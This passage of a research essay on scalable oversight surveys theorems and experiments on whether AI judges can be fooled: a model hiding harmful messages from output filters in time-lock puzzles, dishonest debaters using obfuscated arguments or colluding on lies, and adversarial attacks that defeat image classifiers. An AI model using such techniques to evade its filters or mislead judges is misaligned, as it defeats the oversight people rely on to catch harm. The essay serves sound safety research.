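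A constructed task supports the computational explanation. Ordinary learning is easy in this task because an efficient algorithm can find a simple linear rule that separates the two classes. A robust classifier, which withstands large changes to the input, also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But it depends on a small set of directions hidden among many others, and along those directions the data match Gaussian noise in all their simpler statistics. The proof shows that any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as gradient descent and most standard methods do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension to find a robust classifier.

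A developer who faced this task could retrain against attacks indefinitely and never reach the robust classifier. That supports the fifth premise in principle. But Bubeck and colleagues designed the data to hide the answer, and nothing suggests that true and false claims in ordinary text are arranged this way. They note that people seem to classify images robustly, with few errors. This is evidence that a robust classifier for natural images exists, but not that any training method will find it. The theorem also concerns small changes to the input and a classifier working alone, with nobody to point out the hidden directions.

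### Harm that no filter can detect

The most recent major result is about language models directly. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters, which are programs that inspect a model's prompts or outputs and block the harmful ones. An output filter is a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. They proved that for any language model with sufficiently varied outputs, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient output filter can tell them from the first model's.

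The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. In the classic version, the puzzle's maker multiplies two secret primes to get a number N and picks a number r. The solver has to find the result of squaring r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N. For example, let N = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows the primes can divide the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and get 2^4 = 16 at once. Everyone else has to square ten times to reach 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and an enormous t, the shortcut is still fast, and cryptographers believe that people who don't know the primes can't shorten the squaring or split it among many computers.

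A language model uses random numbers to choose each word-piece. The second model replaces these numbers with a harmful message locked in a puzzle. Because the locked message looks random, the text looks exactly like the first model's. Anyone who knows the first model's probabilities can work backwards from the text to the numbers, but those numbers will look like noise. Harm is defined as if nature could open the puzzle and read the message.

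Ball and colleagues' main theorem on prompt filters applies only when the filter is considerably faster than the model, since the model itself must solve the puzzle. Their theorem on output filters holds even when the filter runs longer than the model, because the model only has to create puzzles and can make them far too hard for itself to solve. A stronger judge is therefore not always a remedy in scalable oversight.

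This result is the strongest support any theorem gives to the premise that judges err, because it covers every efficient judge at once and no retraining could help. But the harm depends on a message that nobody can read in any reasonable time, and it is hard to think of a false summary or an unsafe program that works like this. Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognize, and that the model they construct for the prompt theorem may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief took more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. They think a more natural case would be a complicated business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

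The theorem describes a deceiver that already intends to deceive and knows how to hide it. It doesn't support the claim that optimizing for the verdict produces deception. If no filter can distinguish the harmful outputs from the harmless ones, then a filter gives both the same scores on average. Training on those scores therefore doesn't push a model towards harm, and the second model has to be malicious for some other reason.

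A rival model would also change the situation if it knew the two primes. It could open the puzzle in a moment and show the judge the message, and the judge could multiply the primes and check the result almost as fast. Without the primes, the rival could do no better than the filter.

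## Theorems that favour the honest side when an opponent can answer

The rival who knows the two primes is an extreme case of what debate is supposed to provide. Once an opponent can give a reply y, the deceiver can no longer just maximize J(x) and has to solve

max over x of (min over y of J(x, y)).

When an opponent can answer, a lie that the judge would believe on its own fails if any one reply exposes it. Irving and colleagues write the yes-or-no version of this exchange as a logical formula: there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still answers yes.

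Replies can also hurt the honest side. If there are ten sound objections to a lie and the judge wrongly dismisses each with probability 0.3, independently, the lie survives all ten about six times in a million. But if the judge also wrongly accepts one in 100 unsound objections, and an honest speaker's opponent can look through 1,000 of them before choosing one, the honest statement survives only 0.004% of the time. So an opponent helps only if the judge can tell sound objections from unsound ones. The theorems in favour of debate ensure this by reducing each dispute to a claim so small that, by assumption, the judge gets it right.

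### Halving a long sum

Suppose Alice adds up eight receipts (12, 7, 30, 5, 9, 14, 21 and 6) and claims they come to 114. The true total is 104. Bob knows this, but the judge has time for only one addition.

Bob asks for the running total after four receipts, and Alice correctly answers 54. Her final total is wrong, so her false step must be in the second half. Bob asks for the total after six. Alice says 87, but the correct total is 77, so the false step is the fifth or the sixth. Bob asks for the total after five, and she correctly says 63. Alice is therefore claiming that 63 + 14 = 87, which the judge rejects.

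Alice could have changed her story and given the true total, 77, after six receipts. She would then have had to get from 77 to 114 by adding 21 and 6, so the false step would only have moved to a later addition. A million receipts would take about 20 questions, and the judge would still check one addition.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Bob picks the half where her count is wrong, and they repeat this until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. In both examples, Bob must know the correct subtotals to tell which half to pick.

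### What perfect play can reach

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources they require. A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues showed that such a judge can settle harder problems as the debate gets longer:

| Set-up | What decides the answer | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | The judge's own calculation | P |
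| One model argues | Whether any argument convinces the judge | NP |
| One claim and one reply | Whether any claim survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | Whether Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play by both debaters yields the right answer. This theorem holds because every such problem is equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that...", and the debaters take turns choosing the moves and replies. The judge needn't read the whole debate, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduces a measure of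 the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect.

The first premise of the argument from search is that the judge errs somewhere. That premise doesn't hold in the theorem, because the judge that "one can choose" is a program whose verdict on the final position is correct by construction. The debaters also have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry that human judges are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They also note that the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.

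### Flaws that nobody can find

Equal strength between the debaters was not enough to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime, although nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which. A debater who could always identify a false claim could factor the number by repeated halving, and much of modern cryptography relies on such factoring being infeasible.

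Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a real judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different. But they found a general method that was harder to spot. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains plenty of false but plausible claims, and neither side knows which ones are false.

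The judge then sees a long argument in which nearly every step is correct. One debater says it is sound, and the other says it contains a flaw somewhere. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, and a dishonest opponent can raise the same vague objection to it. If one step in a million is false, checking 1,000 steps at random finds it only 0.1% of the time.

The deceiver wins here even though the judge makes no mistake, because the honest side can't find the damaging reply. The minimum over y exists, but nobody can find it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with debaters of limited power, we can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many flaws. Later protocols rely on one or the other of these kinds of argument.

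### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, must write out every step of an argument that a person could check in full with enough patience. Her opponent, Bob, reads it all and points to one faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because any flaw must be in a written step.

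The theorem depends on having two competing provers. An earlier result shows that a judge can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover, but that result fails when the computation consults a black box. With two competing provers, the judge can verify these computations too. Human opinion is a black box in this sense, since nobody can write down the program behind it.

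They also allow for noise in human opinions, treating each one as a random draw with a fixed probability of "yes" that Alice has to state. If she says that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in some study and Bob objects, the judge polls raters and compares the results with her figure. Irving and colleagues had noticed that, in a simulation of random events, a dishonest Alice could choose each outcome so that every step looked plausible but the end result was extremely improbable. The 2023 protocol prevents this by combining a random number from each debater, so that neither controls the outcome.

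The number of human judgements that polling requires grows as K², where K is a constant that limits how sensitive the conclusion is to the opinions. If no opinion's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than Kδ. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written polls about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, although a machine-checked version uses different constants.

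The larger limitation is that the full argument must exist in a form people can follow, and the judge must be able to check a faulty step without redoing the rest. In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that judges had to do their own derivation to verify an argument, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

### Arguments that tolerate mistakes

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. At the end, a human judges the subclaim in place of Bob, and Alice earns a reward in proportion to the error in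 his estimate if she named its direction correctly.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error there is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

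But an honest Alice might offer ten true subclaims that are all needed for the conclusion. Bob can give the same estimates and again be off by only 0.1. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

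For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires all of 100 subclaims to be true, a single error overturns it and ρ is 100. The original definition of stability contained a mistake that broke the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

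Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasize that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because without it true answers lose along with false ones. Requiring stability excludes most long mathematical proofs, for which they suggest machine-checked proofs instead. The requirement restricts empirical science less, since a conclusion that depends on one study deserves suspicion anyway.

The guarantee against lies also holds only on average over questions, and for each fixed Alice it shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 8^q for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires the true answers. Experiments would have to test whether training finds such a Bob.

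*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these weaknesses. In its protocol, Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive, and she loses if it is. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights he can calculate from the argument's structure, and they repeat the process. If Alice says that two thirds of papers support her claim when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she cites as support must be false examples. A random pick from those she cites therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one.

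Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch the lie 99% of the time. If each level has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Honesty is now each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box.

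An opponent may be unnecessary when an argument is this robust. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations that consult human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, or if the answers have a special algebraic structure.

### Learning from verdicts alone

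All of these protocols assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this. In each round, the Proposer answers a new question and exchanges arguments with a Responder. The debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one the judge actually follows. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false, whatever the verdict.

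A natural objective for each debater is to minimize its worst-case loss, the largest number of rounds it could lose, but this gives the Responder no reason to prefer any strategy over never objecting. In the worst case, the Proposer always gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does.

Lechner and colleagues construct an example where this fails badly. There is one yes-or-no question, and the Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. After the good argument, the judge gives the true answer regardless of the Responder's reply. After the bad argument, the judge gives whatever answer the Responder gives. The Proposer starts at random and changes its choice only after losing, so it starts with the false answer and the bad argument with probability 1/4. If the Responder always agrees, the judge then accepts the false answer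 in every round and the Proposer never changes its choice. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4.

The alternative is to minimize regret, which for the Responder is its number of losses minus the number of rounds in which the Proposer was irrefutable. To do this, the Responder has to object whenever an objection could work. In the example, it always contradicts the Proposer, which then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right combination.

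The general guarantee is that mistakes never exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Exactly one debater loses each round, so their losses add up to T. The irrefutable rounds contain no mistakes, so the number of mistakes is at most T minus the number of irrefutable rounds, which equals the sum of the regrets. A Responder trained on its actual wins would probably learn to object in this example too, since agreeing earns it nothing. The result is therefore a stronger criticism of the worst-case objective than of ordinary training.

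Low regret isn't always achievable. In another example, regret-minimizing opponents are wrong in half of all rounds in the worst case, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperation deserves more study. But a deceiver has no reason to cooperate to find the truth, and Irving and colleagues warned that debaters who share a reward for appearing honest could collude on consistent lies.

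Wrong verdicts cause disproportionately many mistakes in this model. If cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, there are cases where k wrong verdicts make every learner err on the order of k × d times. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, where the learner sees true labels apart from k wrong ones, the error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels. The debaters in this model want to learn the truth, so the extra mistakes come from wrong verdicts that neither of them is looking for.

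### Errors that search can steer towards

The theorems differ in what they ask of the honest side, but less in what they ask of the judge:

| Result | What the honest side needs | What the judge must get right |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem | Perfect play | Every final position |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An argument written out in full | Every disputed step, apart from independent noise |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument, or good estimates of where flaws lie | Every final claim |
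| Li and colleagues | A stable argument, or random checks with the right weights | Every final claim |
| Lechner and colleagues | Low regret, or cooperation | Every verdict, or all but k at a cost that grows with k × d |

If the same sum has a million receipts, and the judge accepts some false result in one addition out of 10,000, then Alice can fool the judge on about 100 of the additions. The judge would almost certainly catch a false step put in a random place, but Alice needs only one of those 100. She adds correctly up to that point, inserts the false result the judge will accept, and adds correctly afterwards. Bob plays perfectly and keeps halving the dispute until only the false step is left, but the judge approves it.

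Polling raters doesn't fix an error that most of them share. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training but require a separate argument that systematic error is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in AI research, too, optimization concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

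Stability helps against a dishonest Alice. In the example with 99 papers, if she says that 66 support her claim, she must get the judge to accept at least 17 false examples, instead of one, to be safe from any check. That is much harder if the judge's errors are unrelated, though a single bias might cause all 17. But a dishonest Bob can choose which claim to challenge, so against an honest Alice he needs only one true claim that the judge would reject. A trusted random draw would take this choice away from him, but the judge's error rate on the drawn claims would then have to be well below 1/ρ^d, or honest players would lose about as often as liars.

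A weaker assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but we don't know which ones. For this case, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited power, Alice then wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors within that limit. The problem is unsolved for debaters with limited power.

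The proposal must also specify which questions the fraction covers. Suppose people misjudge one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet. If trained debaters learn to end half their debates on questions that people misjudge, the judge will be wrong in half the debates, even though the judge hasn't changed. The error rate therefore has to hold on the questions that debaters reach after training to win, which developers can at least collect.

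In a debate with a single claim and reply, the judge's accuracy needs to meet only two conditions. The judge must accept at least one reply as damaging to every false answer, however Alice presents it, and at least one presentation of the true answer must leave no reply that the judge accepts as damaging. The judge may be wrong about any number of other claims. Debaters of limited power must also be able to find the damaging replies and that presentation of the true answer. The argument from search shows that the judge would approve a great many falsehoods without an opponent, but not that any of them would survive the best reply.

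## Image classifiers: more than ten years of attack and defence

The theorems don't determine how much search it takes to find a judge's errors, or how many of those errors retraining removes. Researchers have measured both for image classifiers, in the longest-running contest so far between search and a learned judge. The judge is a classifier that names what a picture shows, and the deceiver is an attacker who gains when the name is wrong.

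According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that small changes to an image could make even the best classifiers fail, and that the altered images also fooled networks with different designs and training data. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph that a network correctly labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the network labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in the ten years after 2013.

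### How the attack works

CIFAR-10, the most common test, consists of photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03.

Suppose that a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The weights have an average size of 0.01. The attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 push in the same direction, so together they lower it by

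3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

The classifier now gives the wrong answer for every cat that used to score less than 0.96, although no pixel has visibly changed. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by coin toss, the effects would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.017. Searching for the right directions makes the same amount of change about 55 times as effective, which is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

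Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks behave almost linearly in high-dimensional input spaces, and that this is a main cause of the weakness. To find the worst direction, the attacker uses the network's loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows which way to move each pixel value to increase the loss. The attacker moves each value a small step that way, cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

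Training uses the same calculation but adjusts the weights to lower the loss. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Ordinary software has no such shortcut, so people have to look for its bugs one by one.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network without defences that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 0%.

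### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training uses the attack to produce training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the formula behind the method that Madry and colleagues published in 2017:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a permitted change and θ stands for the weights of the network f. L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss largest, and the defender looks for weights that keep the average of these largest losses low. In practice, the two searches alternate:

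1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image, typically with ten gradient steps against the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

The ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

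Robustness also takes more data, as Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggests. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues added images from an image generator to the original CIFAR-10 training photographs. Under a 40-step attack, their network classified 56.9% of images correctly when trained on the originals alone, and 73.8% when generated images made up nine tenths of the training data.

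Adversarially trained networks are still less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of the 186 adversarially trained networks on a public leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the standard limits, the robust networks were on average less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A judge with the same trade-off would make more mistakes about honest outputs, which could cancel some of the benefit of resisting dishonest ones.

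The second step of adversarial training is a weak point because a search of ten gradient updates finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one. If training changes the network so that this particular search misses errors, the training loss falls even though the errors remain.

### Defences that only looked sound

Robust accuracy has the same problem, because nobody can try every permitted change. Researchers count an image as safe when their attacks fail on it. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes any defence look more robust than it is.

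Many early defences disrupted the gradient without removing the classifier's errors, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round the pixel values before passing them to the classifier. The output then changes only in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can still find the errors by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function.

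In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on disrupted gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. By 2020, designers commonly tested their defences against attacks adapted to them, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they studied that year.

Carlini's talk includes an example from a leading security conference. The defended network had an accuracy of 92%, but when Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. The attack was clearly going in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

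A simple check for this kind of mistake is to let the attacker change every pixel by any amount. Robust accuracy should then be 0%, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballot papers, ran this check with several standard attacks. One of them still left a network with an apparent robust accuracy of 16%, so the researchers refined a different attack for their main results.

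Since 2020, most researchers have tested defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. When its designers ran it on published defences, almost all had lower accuracy under attack than originally reported. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Bunzel used, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and excludes defences that merely disrupt gradients.

AI agents can now do some of the work of adapting attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the accuracy of one defended classifier from 93% to zero, and agents brought several others below 2%. Another defence kept 80% accuracy against all three agents that attacked it. Many of the broken defences were practice exercises and so probably easier to break than published ones, but the agents were far weaker than those of late 2026.

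Many of the broken defences had only kept one search method from finding their errors, so they mostly provide little evidence about retraining, though this history is often told as a series of victories for search. A developer could be misled about a judge in the same way. If a model fails to exploit the judge during a training run, the judge may be sound, or the model may have searched badly.

### The record since 2017

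The table shows how the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet has changed over time. The ImageNet test uses larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and the attacker may change each pixel value by only 4/255.

| Year | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 44% | |
| 2019 | 59.5% | |
| 2020 | 65.9% | |
| 2021 | 66.6% | |
| 2022 | | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 71.0% |
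| 2025 | 75.0% | |

The first CIFAR-10 figure is for Madry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack. The 2019 figure is from a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, and the 2020 and 2021 figures are from *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025). The first ImageNet figure is from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022).

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 record from 71.07% to 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the same network to 75.28% without retraining it, by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. This blocks small variations that an attacker could use. But the gradient is zero wherever a value is replaced, so some of the gain could come from gradient masking. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% in 2025 by adversarial training alone, so their figure is safer to rely on.

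In a July 2026 survey, Bunzel found the same 75.28% at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which listed no network newer than 2024. Researchers may have reached a limit, or they may have moved on to language models. In 2020 Carlini hoped the trend would lead to about 90% within a few years, and later described the result as a plateau. That seems a little too harsh given the newer figures, since the attack now succeeds on 25% of images, down from about 56% in 2017. But progress has been far slower than the early trend suggested.

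On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues made the largest single gain, 11.4 points. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. Earlier robust networks had at most about 200 million parameters and mostly used the standard 1.3 million images. The result agrees with the prediction that robustness takes more parameters and more data, although the experiment doesn't test Bubeck and Sellke's formula. The network also did better against attacks it had not trained on. The attacks used in training limited the change to each pixel value. Against attacks that instead limited the total change across the image, measured in two different ways, the network beat the best earlier results for networks trained in the same way by about 13 and 14 points.

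These results contradict the strongest version of the fifth premise, that retraining removes only the errors somebody has found. If that were true, adversarial training would not help with new images, and robust accuracy on the test set would have stayed near zero. Instead, it has risen to about 75%. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because after years of retraining an attacker can still find an error near one in four test images.

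### How much of the remaining gap is real

To find out whether more computing power would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They fitted the results to a formula that, for generated images as good as real ones, reads

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. To match human performance, a developer would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind their own best network.

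Such a long extrapolation is fragile, and it covers only one family of network designs and one training method. A better method would change its constants. Bartoldson and colleagues had beaten the previous record holder with a network less than a third of the size, using the same amount of training compute. The 10^30 figure is good evidence that enlarging these networks won't solve the problem, but weak evidence about other methods.

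They then asked why the curve should level off below 100%. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly matched its label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

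To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right.

| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, on average | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The network scores 26 points below a perfect score but only about 17 points below people, so more than a third of the apparent gap comes from the test itself. In those cases the attacker succeeded by changing what the picture showed, which is no longer deception. Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the difference between the network and people stays at about 17 points. On the valid images, the network makes nearly six times as many errors as people do.

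The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the images they labelled came from a search for the network's errors. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgement, so the experiment can't show how well people would do against an equally thorough search for their own errors. The agreement between the scaling law's 90% and the human 90% might be partly a coincidence, since an attack on a better network would produce different images, and a different share of them might be invalid. Three labellers from one research team are also a small sample.

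### When the attacker can choose any image

All of these figures assume that an attacker can change each pixel value by at most a few hundredths. Image classifiers do much worse without this limit, and a model that writes an answer for a judge has no such limit.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a classifier assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary classifier, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Photographs from one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure, or about 20 by another. Almost every possible image is therefore close to one that the classifier confidently labels a cat but that looks like static to a person.

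Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted a narrower range of images. The images accepted by the most robust networks still varied in about 250 directions, and most of them looked like noise. A few, from the classes with the fewest directions, were recognizable as a dog or a horse. Adversarial training against small changes therefore reduces how many nonsense images a classifier accepts, but it still accepts a great many.

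Static would be easy to reject with a separate check. To rule it out, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched only among pictures that an image generator can produce. They took pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for pictures that the two confidently put in different classes. Their search used no gradients. In each round, it generated 22 pictures, scored them with both classifiers and moved towards the better ones. A search lasted at most 500 rounds, so it needed no more than 11,000 pictures. The method produced all 1,008 pictures that the experiment required.

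Sixty people then chose between the two classes for these pictures. The four classifiers in the search agreed with people about half the time, largely because each picture makes two classifiers disagree, so at most one of them can match any given person. Results from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in the search are more informative. They agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, compared with 81.3% agreement between people and the 50% expected from guessing.

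This may be the image experiment most relevant to the argument from search. The searcher could choose freely among plausible outputs and saw only the judges' scores, and thousands of tries were enough to find pictures on which robust classifiers failed. Classifiers that nobody had targeted also did worse than people on these pictures, so the errors found by one search are partly shared by other classifiers.

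### What carries over to judges of text

In the image tests, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, and no honest competitor tries to influence the classifier. Robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether falsehoods outscore the best true answer, so a learned judge of text with a robust accuracy of 75% would not necessarily reward lies a quarter of the time.

An image attacker also has the classifier's weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the loss. Text consists of separate words or word-pieces, which can't be adjusted slightly as a pixel can. A gradient is therefore a much poorer guide, and Kwa and colleagues' gradient-guided search for text that a reward model would overrate found only modest scores. When Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend for this reason, Carlini agreed that it might, since a text offers far fewer possible inputs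 than an image, but added that it would be much harder to know whether a defence worked. Carlini could find out in two days for an image classifier, and knew of nobody who could do so for a language model.

Reinforcement learning partly makes up for the missing gradient. Like Reznik and colleagues' search, it needs only the judge's scores, and a training run can collect a very large number of them. The model being trained can also use what it learns from one question on the next, whereas the usual image attack starts over with every photograph.

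The most important difference for retraining is where the correct labels come from. In adversarial training, they come from the original images. If the original photograph showed a cat, the attacked one almost certainly does too, because the permitted change is so small. The defender can therefore generate millions of attacks and label them without asking anyone. This method is imperfect, as the 727 invalid images show, and Bartoldson and colleagues found signs that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images.

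Unlike an altered image, a new answer to a question has no labelled original to take its label from. Anyone who retrains a reward model on outputs optimized against it therefore needs another way to tell which high scores were mistakes.

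## Go programs: superhuman players that stay beatable

The rules of the board game Go determine who has won, so every finished game has a reliable label. A program that loses to a new trick can learn from the result without a person identifying which of its judgements was wrong. The best Go programs are also far better than people at their task, unlike the robust image classifiers. If skill and reliable labels were enough to remove a learned judge's exploitable errors, these programs should have none left.

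### Why Go is a hard test

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

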